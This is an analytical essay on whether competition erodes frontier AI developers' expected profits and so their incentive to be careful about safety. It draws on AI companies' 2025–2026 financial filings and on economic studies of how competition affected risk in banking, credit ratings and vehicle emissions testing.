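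Governments could charge developers for the danger before anything goes wrong. Trout has proposed that governments collect premiums for disasters too large for private insurers, and spend the money on safety. A developer that couldn't pay $10 trillion after an accident could pay $10 billion a year for a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing one. It would then have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than it saved in premiums, whatever the company was worth. However, the government would have to estimate the danger, and a developer would gain nothing from precautions the government couldn't see.

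## How large and how durable frontier developers' profits are

If competition is making developers reckless by eroding large expected profits, margins and valuations should fall as rivals catch up. People who see AI as a race expect high valuations alongside fierce rivalry, because investors are paying for a chance of backing the winner. People who expect customers to discipline developers must assume that customers can leave easily and are profitable enough to be worth keeping. The size of profits matters least to the argument that developers bear too little of the harm, since even a company worth $2 trillion could cover at most a fifth of the $10 trillion accident in the earlier example.

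### What the accounts show

The most reliable figures available are Anthropic's results up to 2025, because American securities rules require audited accounts for the full years in a prospectus. Its operating loss grew from $551 million in 2023 to $8.06 billion in 2025, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its 2026 results are the company's own figures, which auditors may not have approved yet.

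OpenAI's figures come from leaks and from documents it showed investors. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a 2025 loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts that he had seen and that, he says, the Financial Times verified. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives a much smaller loss. Both may be right, since $34 billion in spending exceeds $13 billion in revenue by about $21 billion. The larger loss presumably also includes charges that don't come from running the business, as Anthropic's net loss does. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* covers the third quarter of 2026 and relies on documents that The Wall Street Journal had viewed.

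| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.06 billion | about $21 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | 11% | −109% |

The 11 percent is a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic's adjusted margin leaves out share awards to staff and some other costs, and OpenAI's adjustments may differ. Share awards help keep staff, so they belong among the costs a firm must cover before it earns rents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made $1.62 billion on the adjusted measure but lost $693 million after all operating costs, so by that standard it had not yet earned any rents. Its operations still brought in $3.93 billion in cash, more than the $482 million it spent on equipment, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by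 the numbers*.

Revenue run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, are less reliable than Anthropic's or OpenAI's quarterly results. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May. OpenAI's was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion less than earlier press reports had claimed. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) attributes the difference to the method of calculation. Comparisons between the two companies are also unreliable. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes the part of the price that a reseller keeps, so its sales look larger than those of companies that report net revenue.

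A gross margin would show how much of each sale remains after the cost of serving the customer. The closest published figure is the cost of computing as a share of revenue. At Anthropic, this fell from 201 percent in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But that cost covers training new models as well as running existing ones, so a developer could lower the ratio by training less, and outsiders cannot tell from it how profitable an ordinary sale is.

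### Why the profits may not last

If two firms make the same product at the same cost, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. They keep undercutting each other until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. The firms then earn nothing toward what they spent beforehand, which for an AI developer includes the cost of training the model.

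Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to models fits this theory unusually well. The leading models perform alike, customers can compare them on public tests, and routing software lets a business send its requests to any provider. They also looked at railways, electricity, telecommunications and airlines, where the firms that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. They calculate that at a 5 percent net margin, firms would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years. This probably overstates the problem, because firms normally deduct depreciation on their data centres before reporting net profit.

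Evidence from 2026 supports part of the theory. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mozilla and the research institute Epoch AI both estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Anthropic warned investors that differences between advanced models "may narrow".

A short lead is less of a problem if the same company soon regains it. Anthropic had what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Its revenue still rose 47 percent that quarter, after rising about 145 percent in the one before. If weaker models were the cause, falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing its sales. (Mowshowitz mentions seasonal demand as another possible cause.)

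The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. That is a fall of 97 percent, or a halving roughly every four months. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September.

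Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower margins, because costs have fallen too. Suppose the price of a given amount of text fell from $17 to 50 cents while the cost of producing it fell from $10 to 20 cents. The developer's margin would rise from 41 to 60 percent, but its profit on that text would fall from $7 to 30 cents, so it would have to sell about 23 times as much to make the same total profit. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that even a 90 percent price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace.

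On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed 13 percent of the text in April and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Its models must therefore have cost nearly twice the average price of all the others for the same amount of text, or more. Many customers moved their routine work to cheap models but continued to pay a premium for some tasks. People who use a routing service probably find switching easier than most businesses do.

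In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that these fast followers would limit prices even if the leading developers stopped undercutting one another. They compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The gap suggests that the followers limit prices only loosely, since customers paid over twenty times as much for the better model. The limit may also be weakening. One reader of the essay replied that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

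Garicano and Saa-Requejo's other reason for doubt is the cost of staying ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, or nearly 14 times every three years. A developer that takes profits instead of reinvesting them soon loses its lead. They give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put all its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

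### Keeping customers by selling more than a model

Narayanan and Kapur accept most of this but expect developers to escape by selling products built on their models. A business that uses an AI agent for a year gives it documents, instructions and a record of past work, and employees learn to depend on the agent. Changing the underlying model might take minutes, but replacing the rest would be slow and expensive. Their most extreme case is an agent that works with every team in a company, like an employee who knows how everything is done. They see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. Buyers also can't easily judge the quality of advice or writing, so they may stay with a supplier they trust even if a rival is cheaper.

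But developers may not be the ones who benefit. Most business data sits in other software companies' systems, and Microsoft and Google can add AI to products their customers already pay for. Large customers may refuse to sign unless they can take their data elsewhere. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that companies usually forbid developers to train on their data, so a developer can't use it to improve its models and pull further ahead. They think coding may be an exception.

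Anthropic's *net revenue retention* measures growth in customers' spending more than their loyalty. For every $100 that customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, counting those who had left or cut back. The figure would be the same if customers responsible for half of the original spending had left and the others had increased theirs eighteenfold. Customers can also cut back without cancelling, since Anthropic billed 83 percent of its 2025 revenue by usage, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

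Anthropic also depends on a few very large customers. Five of them provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's Greek-language article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. That averages about $1.7 billion each. A customer of that size can bargain hard over price and afford to build the tools it needs to switch providers.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that developers can't rely on customer lock-in. Anthropic overtook it in sales within a year, partly because of a popular coding tool, even though OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world. But most of Anthropic's gains may have come from customers new to the market, in which case OpenAI could have kept nearly all of its existing customers.

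If lock-in does work, it will have opposite effects on two parts of the care condition. It raises a developer's franchise value, but it also makes customers less likely to leave after an accident. Suppose lock-in doubles the value of a franchise and reduces the share that an accident would destroy from 80 to 30 percent. The developer would then lose a quarter less in an accident than before, so it would have less reason to be careful despite being much more profitable.

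### What a valuation measures

Investors expect much larger profits than developers have earned so far. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. On November 19, its shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That total includes shares that employees and investors can still claim. The shares already issued were worth about $1.5 trillion at the opening price. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI aims to go public in 2027.

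Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, nearly 30 times its annualised revenue, so it very probably has a lot of franchise value to protect. But a company's market value doesn't directly measure how much reason it has to be careful.

The price is hard to interpret because it includes the chance of winning as well as profits that are already fairly secure. Suppose two developers are each worth $100 billion. One has steady profits with a present value of $100 billion. The other has a 10 percent chance of dominating the market, which would be worth $1 trillion, and otherwise gets nothing. If hurrying raised the second developer's chance to 12 percent but brought a 10 percent risk of ruin, it would be worth 0.9 × 0.12 × $1 trillion = $108 billion, so it would hurry. The steady developer would take the same risk only for an immediate gain of more than $10 billion.

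Debt and other fixed payments cause a second difficulty because they can make shares resemble an option, whose owner profits if things go well and can walk away if they don't. Suppose a careful developer's business is worth $100 billion before it pays its fixed computing bills. If the developer rushes instead, the business is equally likely to be worth $130 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $90 billion. The table shows what the shares would be worth after the bills, in billions of dollars, assuming limited liability.

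| Fixed bills | Shares if careful | Shares if it rushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 |

With bills of $90 billion, rushing doubles the value of the shares while making the whole business worth a tenth less. The shareholders gain $10 billion and the suppliers lose $20 billion, because they would collect only $50 billion if the gamble failed. In this example the shareholders prefer to rush once the bills exceed $70 billion. A rising share price could therefore mean that a developer has become less careful. (The example assumes that no third party has guaranteed the payments.)

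Anthropic's commitments are large, but its position looks more like the middle row of the table. The commitments total $895 billion, excluding another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. If investors had already subtracted the $895 billion when they valued the company at $2 trillion, the business was worth about $2.9 trillion before its commitments, which equaled roughly 31 percent of that value. That value would have to fall by more than half before the commitments reached 70 percent of it.

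Even this probably overstates the burden, because payments due in ten years have a lower present value and Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts. Tully reports that 70 percent of the $630 billion in Anthropic's main computing agreements is non-cancellable.

A fall of that size is possible, though. Some investors reduced their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week in October, according to Khaleej Times. A larger fall would probably come with weaker sales, and most of the developer's bills would stay the same. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. After such a fall, a developer would be most tempted to gamble and have the least money to spend on safety.

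OpenAI may be closer to needing a gamble to succeed. Blake, citing the Financial Times, puts its projected cash shortfall from 2026 to 2030 at about $278 billion. If shareholders fund most of it, they bear the losses themselves and have less reason to take bad risks. If OpenAI borrows the money instead, its shares become more like those in the bottom row.

### Whether competition has lowered expected profits

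The October fall in Anthropic's valuation is the closest thing to direct evidence that competition reduced how much investors expected a developer to earn. It came after Anthropic disclosed some financial details to investors, and TechCentral.ie links it to slower growth, some of which may have been caused by rivals' better models. But investors were also selling AI shares around the world because they doubted that spending on data centres would pay off. Anthropic's valuation was back at $2 trillion a few weeks later, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of expected profit.

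OpenAI has lost market share to competitors. Its share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from about 74 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in the third quarter of 2026, although the difference between gross and net reporting exaggerates the drop. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut prices to win customers back. Still, its revenue in that quarter alone was about 75 percent of its revenue for all of 2025. Its adjusted margin also improved from −150 percent in the second quarter to −109 percent in the third, so the price cuts had not increased its overall loss per dollar of sales.

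Growth like this can hide the effect of competition. Suppose investors expect an industry to earn $100 billion in future profits and one developer to earn 60 percent of that. A year later, they expect the industry to earn $300 billion, but the developer's share has dropped to 30 percent. Its expected profits have risen from $60 billion to $90 billion, but they would have been $180 billion if it had kept its share. Competition has halved what its franchise value would have been, but the developer still has more to lose than it had a year earlier. It will be more careful than before only if the gain from taking risks has grown more slowly than its expected profits.

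It is plausible but unproven that competition is already eroding franchise value in AI. There is much stronger evidence that competition lowers prices than that it lowers expected profits. A slowdown in demand would be a better test, because developers could then gain customers mainly by taking them from one another.

### The figures that would settle it

Audited margins for each generation of models would help most in judging how large and durable profits are. A developer would report what it spent on training a model, what the model earned over its life and what it cost to run. Suppose one generation costs $10 billion to train and brings in $15 billion after running costs, while the next costs $24 billion and brings in $26 billion. Revenue after running costs has grown by about 73 percent, but profit has fallen from $5 billion to $2 billion. Quarterly accounts that combine old models' sales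 with new models' training costs can obscure this decline for years.

Developers could also publish how many of last year's customers still buy from them, and how much those customers spent before any growth in usage. Weekly spending by the same customers before and after a rival's release would show how much a lead is worth and how quickly it disappears. Comparing that with spending before and after the breaches of July 2026 would also show researchers whether customers who leave for a better model would leave for a safer one.

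## What greater competition did to risk in banking

Outsiders can't yet tell from AI developers' accounts whether competition has lowered expected profits, let alone whether that has made any developer careless. Banks have a much longer record. They publish accounts, many have traded shares, and enough of them fail for economists to look for patterns. According to the franchise-value argument, competition reduces the profits a bank expects, and a bank with less to lose takes more risk. Some economists have tested only the second claim, while others have looked directly at whether competition leads to more failures.

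### Banks with more to lose

A balance sheet doesn't show what a bank's charter is worth, so Keeley estimated it from share prices. Suppose a bank's books show assets of $100 billion and debts of $95 billion. If investors value its shares at $8 billion, they are in effect valuing its assets at 95 + 8 = $103 billion, which is 1.03 times their book value. The extra 3 percent is a rough measure of the charter's value.

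Keeley studied 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. He found that this ratio tended to fall when states relaxed their limits on bank expansion. Banks with higher ratios held more capital relative to their assets, measured at market value. They also paid lower interest rates on certificates of deposit that exceeded the insurance limit. Holders of those certificates would lose money if the bank failed, so the lower rates suggest that they thought these banks were safer.

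The result on interest rates is better evidence than the result on capital, because share prices affect both the ratio and the measure of capital. If the shares in the example rise in value from $5 billion to $8 billion, the ratio goes from 1.00 to 1.03 and capital goes from 5 to 7.8 percent of assets. The bank then looks both more valuable and more cautious, even though it hasn't changed its behavior.

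*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found a similar pattern in later balance sheets and share returns, from 1986 to 1994. Banks with high franchise value held more capital and had less risky portfolios, mainly because they spread their lending more widely. But Demsetz and colleagues list efficiency and lending relationships as sources of franchise value, alongside protection from rivals. A bank may be both valuable and safe because it is well managed, in which case sheltering a badly run bank from competition wouldn't make it safer.

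Managers also have their own reasons to avoid risk. A chief executive whose career depends on one bank may turn down a gamble that shareholders with many investments would welcome. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) found that both franchise value and ownership affected how much risk banks took. Ownership mattered mainly at banks with little franchise value, where shareholders had the most to gain from gambling.

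### Towns just above 6,000 inhabitants

A thriving local economy could both attract new banks to a town and increase lending there, as Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, explains. So when lending grows quickly in a town with many banks, competition may not be the cause. To measure the effect of competition, an economist would ideally make it harder to open a bank in some towns, chosen at random, and leave other towns alone.

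In the late nineteenth century, American law required the founders of a national bank to put up at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, and at least $100,000 in a town of more than 6,000 and up to 50,000. The law used the population in the latest published census. When a new census put a town above 6,000, the minimum for new banks there doubled, but existing banks didn't have to raise more capital.

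*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) used this rule to compare existing banks in towns of nearly the same size that differed mainly in how easily a new rival could open. The data cover every national bank from 1867 to 1904 and the censuses of 1870, 1880 and 1890. More than 95 percent of the towns had only one or two national banks, so even one newcomer would have changed the market considerably.

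The table shows what happened in the decade after a census, using figures from a replication, *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023).

| Outcome | Average in the whole sample | Estimated difference just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Growth in a bank's loans | 27% | 12 to 15 points lower |
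| Banks that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Banks holding a lot of seized property | 7% | 8 points lower |

Banks that faced easier entry by competitors lent more, failed more often, and held more property seized from borrowers who hadn't repaid. But Carlson and colleagues found lower farm output per person where entry was harder, which they link to reduced lending.

The estimated effect on failures is larger than the average failure rate. This is possible because the average includes much smaller towns, but it implies that banks just below the threshold failed unusually often and banks just above it almost never failed. If banks near the threshold failed at the average rate, the estimate depends on only about 35 to 45 failures. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

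Calef and colleagues reproduced the failure results exactly but didn't try other versions of that test. Some other results were less robust. When they removed the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the effect on loan growth shrank to roughly 7 to 11 points and mostly lost statistical significance. The effect on entry weakened when they added more controls, though doing so left far fewer towns in the comparison.

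The finding is especially useful because these banks had no deposit insurance and no prospect of a government rescue. Their shareholders also lacked ordinary limited liability. If a bank failed, they could lose their investment and then owe up to the book value of their shares. Competition apparently made banks riskier even though the owners bore more of the loss than shareholders normally do.

The reason for this is less clear. Existing banks behaved differently on either side of the threshold even in towns where no new bank opened. Lending in the protected towns also slowed soon after the census came out, before most new banks would have had time to open. Carlson and colleagues think banks in the less protected towns lent more in order to discourage newcomers.

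That leaves two explanations for the extra failures. A bank with less to lose may have accepted riskier borrowers, as the franchise-value argument predicts. Or it may have lent too quickly to hold on to its market, which is closer to a race. The law changed how easily rivals could enter, which could have affected both, so the experiment can't separate them.

### When states admitted one another's banks

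For much of the twentieth century, American states largely kept out banks from other states. They removed these barriers at different times during the 1980s and 1990s. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023) used these changes in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* to study how competition affected individual banks.

A bank is more likely to expand into a nearby market than a distant one. If a state admits banks from its northern neighbour, a bank near the northern border should face more new competition than one in the far south. Jiang and colleagues estimated the competition facing each bank from its distance to other states and the dates on which its state opened to their banks, a method they also describe in *Competition and Bank Opacity* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2016). Comparing two banks in the same state removes the effect of anything that affected the whole state equally, such as a recession.

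Jiang and colleagues found that more competition substantially increased bank risk. Competition also reduced banks' profits, their power over prices and their charter values, and led them to offer more of the riskier services outside traditional banking. This is the best evidence for the full franchise-value argument, because competition changed expected profits as well as risk. The finding doesn't prove that the fall in charter value caused the extra risk, since competition could have caused both separately.

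Competition made banks riskier, but it also had a benefit. In the paper on opacity, Jiang and colleagues found that it improved the information banks disclosed to the public, which probably helped outsiders judge them better.

Carlson and colleagues point out that when states opened their borders to rival banks, banks could also spread their loans over more places, and many of them merged. Deposit insurance and the prospect of rescues may also have influenced how banks responded. Wider lending would normally make a bank safer, so it is more likely to have hidden some of competition's effect on risk than to have caused that effect. The effect of the mergers is harder to interpret. Corbae and Levine later found a similar trade-off between competition and stability in American data, but they built on this method, so their result isn't fully independent.

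An earlier relaxation of the rules seems to have had the opposite effect. Many states had limited how many branches a bank could open, and Carlson and colleagues cite research by Jayaratne and Strahan showing that the banking system became safer after states lifted these limits. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener found that when large, diversified banks with many branches entered new markets in the 1920s and 1930s, the added competition forced weak banks out and made the remaining ones more efficient.

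A banking system can therefore become safer when its weakest banks leave, even if every remaining bank takes as much risk as before. The same effect could make AI development safer if the careless developers were the ones that left the market, but a race might drive out the careful ones first.

### Evidence that competition makes banks safer

The main evidence against the franchise-value argument comes from comparisons between markets. In 2006, De Nicolo, Boyd and Abu Al Jalal examined whether banks were closer to failure where a few banks held most of the market. They used data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004.

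They measured the risk of failure with a *Z-score*, which is the sum of a bank's return on assets and its capital as a share of assets, divided by the standard deviation of the return. A bank with a 1 percent return, 8 percent capital and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points has a Z-score of (1 + 8)/3 = 3, so its return would have to drop by three standard deviations to use up its capital. Banks in more concentrated markets had lower scores, so they were closer to failure.

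Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2010) reported the same pattern in a follow-up and added evidence about borrowers. Where competition was stronger, borrowers were less risky, banks were less likely to fail, and loans made up a larger share of banks' assets. The result on borrowers fits the argument that cheaper loans encourage safer projects, but it doesn't follow from the franchise-value argument.

But how concentrated a banking market is depends partly on the local economy. A small town that depends on one factory may have enough business for only one bank, and that bank is in danger if the factory closes. The bank would be risky because of the town's economy, and adding a second bank wouldn't help. Comparisons across countries have the same problem on a larger scale, and their results don't all agree. Carlson and colleagues cite another cross-country study, which found fewer bank failures in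 more monopolistic markets.

Spanish data show how much the measure of competition matters. In *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (2013), Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina tested whether the risk of bad loans falls and then rises as competition increases, as Martinez-Miera and Repullo's theory suggests it might. They measured risk as the share of a bank's commercial loans on which borrowers had fallen behind. They measured competition by concentration and by the *Lerner index*, which is the gap between a bank's price and the cost of one more loan, divided by the price. A bank that charges 8 percent for a loan that costs it 6 percent has an index of 0.25.

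The early results showed no link between concentration and bad loans, while the published ones gave some support to the U-shaped pattern. The results for the Lerner index were clearer. Banks with more pricing power over their loans had fewer bad loans, as the franchise-value argument predicts. But a bank that is good at choosing borrowers could have both wide margins and few bad loans, regardless of how many rivals it has.

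In records of individual Spanish business loans from 1992 to 2007, by contrast, credit risk was lower where competition was stronger, so economists can reach opposite conclusions about the same country.

In *Bank competition and stability*, Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013) examined why the relationship between competition and bank stability varies so much across countries. They found that competition weakened banks more in countries with more generous deposit insurance, stricter limits on what banks may do, better developed stock exchanges, more effective sharing of credit information and a less fragile banking system overall.

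The result on deposit insurance is the easiest to explain, since insured depositors have little reason to leave a bank that takes large risks. Sharing credit information may matter because it gives rivals a bank's private knowledge of its customers, making those customers easier to win over. These explanations are less certain than the pattern itself, since countries with generous insurance also differ in many other ways that are hard to measure.

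Beck argued in a World Bank blog post, *Bank Competition and Stability*, that regulation and supervision do more than the degree of competition to determine how fragile banks are. Across the published estimates, the average effect of competition on stability is too small to matter economically, and the result is the same for 35 studies that the original pooled analysis left out. Large effects in opposite directions could also average out to near zero, so this result doesn't show that competition never matters.

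### Why the studies disagree

De Nicolo, Boyd and their co-author complained that most earlier researchers had a good measure of risk or a good measure of competition, but not both. Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating different measures as if they were the same.

Concentration is a poor guide to market power. Two banks that constantly undercut each other have less power over prices than ten banks that each serve a different town. In the American towns, existing banks lent more when entry was easier, even if the number of banks stayed the same, so an economist who only counted banks would have missed the change in competition. Concentration can also rise because of competition, when an efficient bank wins customers from its rivals.

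Safer loans don't always make a safer bank, as in the earlier example of three loan rates. Even if competition made individual Spanish loans safer, it may have left the banks with margins too thin to cover their losses. But if pricing power reduced bad loans, the banks that had it were probably safer overall, because they also had wider margins.

Even a good measure of failure risk may reveal little about a bank's choices. Suppose competition halves the return of the bank in the Z-score example, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The bank is now more fragile, and its score falls from 3 to about 2.8, even though it has made the same loans.

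Market value has a similar problem, because it reflects a bank's prospects as well as its rents. A bank in a growing city may have a high share price because investors expect more business, and few bad loans because its borrowers are doing well. Keeley's ratio would then be high and the bank would look careful, but its charter might explain neither. The bias could also run the other way, since some banks may have high ratios because they gamble at their depositors' or the insurer's expense.

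Changes in law avoid many of these problems, so the study of American towns deserves the most weight, followed by the study of interstate barriers. Both found that competition increased risk. The research on branching also used changes in law and found that banking became safer, but those changes let banks diversify as well as compete. The contrary evidence from Boyd and colleagues rests mainly on comparisons between markets that may differ in many other ways. It still matters because it covers modern banks in poor countries, which may not behave like banks in small American towns in 1880.

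Competition has therefore probably made banks riskier in at least two periods of American history. The evidence that lower charter values were the reason is weaker.

### What carries over to AI developers

Banking in the towns of the National Banking Era had more in common with frontier AI than most modern banking markets do. A few banks served each town, they faced the threat of new rivals, and no insurance fund guaranteed their debts. Existing banks responded before new rivals arrived. If AI developers behave similarly, they could start rushing as soon as they expect strong competition, and their prices and margins would show the pressure too late.

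Modern banks may be a poor guide to how competition affects AI developers, because developers have no insured depositors. A developer's lenders can lose their money, so they have a reason to charge more for risky loans or refuse to make them. Beck and colleagues' result on deposit insurance suggests that competition would do less damage to firms whose creditors have no such protection. But lenders want repayment, so they have little reason to object to a risk that falls mainly on outsiders. They are much more likely to stop a developer from borrowing too heavily than from releasing a model too soon.

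Bank failures measure financial risk, not harm to outsiders. The evidence carries over to safety risk only if the pressure that led banks to make hasty loans would also lead developers to cut their testing short. That is plausible, but loan losses cannot show it.

The lack of routine supervision in AI makes the comparison even harder. Competition could be more dangerous in AI than in banking, because fewer rules limit what a developer can do under pressure. But franchise value could also matter less, because a developer is less likely than a bank to lose it after a serious failure.

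Economists could measure the effect on banks only because so many banks failed. The failure estimates for American towns use 3,650 observations, each following one bank for about a decade, and about 4 percent of them, or roughly 146, ended in failure. If six frontier developers failed at the same rate, the expected number of failures in ten years would be 0.24, which is too few to show whether competition had made them less careful. Researchers would need to study something they can observe much more often, such as how long each developer tests a model before releasing it.

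## What competition and profits did to safety and quality in other industries

A bad loan mostly hurts the bank and the people who lent to it. In other industries, poor quality can hurt investors who trusted a credit rating, people who breathe exhaust fumes or passengers on an aircraft. These harms are closer to what people fear from AI. Economists can also observe poor quality more often than bank failures, since agencies rate thousands of bonds and garages test millions of cars. Competition was associated with lower quality in credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests, but American nuclear reactors seem to have become safer once their owners had to compete. The evidence from airlines is mainly about low profits.

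### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a company is to repay its debts, from AAA at the top to D for default. Borrowers pay for the ratings, so investors can read them for free. A borrower would rather have a high rating than an accurate one, since a high rating lets it borrow at a lower interest rate.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch expanded. Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, for example, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate,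 but only from 12 to 15 percent in most kinds of transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare industries and remove the effect of anything that changed all ratings in the same year.

The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Becker and Milbourn found a smaller effect, about one company in nine, when they compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

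The ratings also became less informative, which matters because higher ratings alone would do little harm if every investor knew how to discount them. The relationship between ratings and the interest rates that investors demanded was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was high (31 percent) than in those where it was low (13 percent). Companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with "investment-grade" ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. A ratio of 1 would mean that the distinction was useless for predicting default.

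Those two ratios are not adjusted for differences between years or industries, and the data contain only 186 defaults. After adjusting for these differences and for companies' financial accounts, Becker and Milbourn still found that ratings lost almost two-thirds of their power to predict default. In their strictest test, the effect was only marginally significant.

Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Fitch's market share was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for credit, and companies' accounts predicted default as well where its share was high as where it was low. Still, Fitch didn't choose its industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) compares the claim that competition inflates ratings with the opposing view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by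 inflating them.

Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation suggested by Klein and Leffler's theory of quality premiums, that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects lower profits, especially if a bond it rates may not fall due for ten or twenty years. But Moody's revenue grew from $457 million to about $2.3 billion between 1997 and 2007, so its expected profits were probably rising. Becker and Milbourn answer that growth makes no difference if it raises the rewards for accuracy and leniency equally.

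But pressure from customers explains the results at least as well. Ratings rose most for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating and perhaps the most reason to take their business elsewhere.

Competition hasn't had the same effect on every kind of financial judgment. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which a second agency improved the ratings of insurance companies, and other research in which competition improved the work of share analysts. Investors who use the analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right.

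### Garages that pass dirty cars

Car owners in New York State have an even plainer reason to want leniency, because a car that fails its emissions test needs repairs, and the cleaner air benefits everyone else far more than the owner. Private garages carry out the tests for a fee that the state set at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. But a garage that passes a dirty car may keep a customer who spends $2,000 a year on servicing and repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11 percent less likely to return to a garage the next year if it had failed their car.

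They analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After they allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7 percent of cars failed on average, so this is equivalent to roughly one failing car in 80 passing instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

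Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more emissions tests if no garage had had a nearby rival. That figure may understate the harm, because the dirtiest 5 percent of cars produce about half of all emissions.

Several comparisons make it unlikely that cars are simply in better condition where there are many garages. Nearby rivals made no difference at garages that had no customers to lose because they tested only the vehicles of their own city, university or company. Rivals also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

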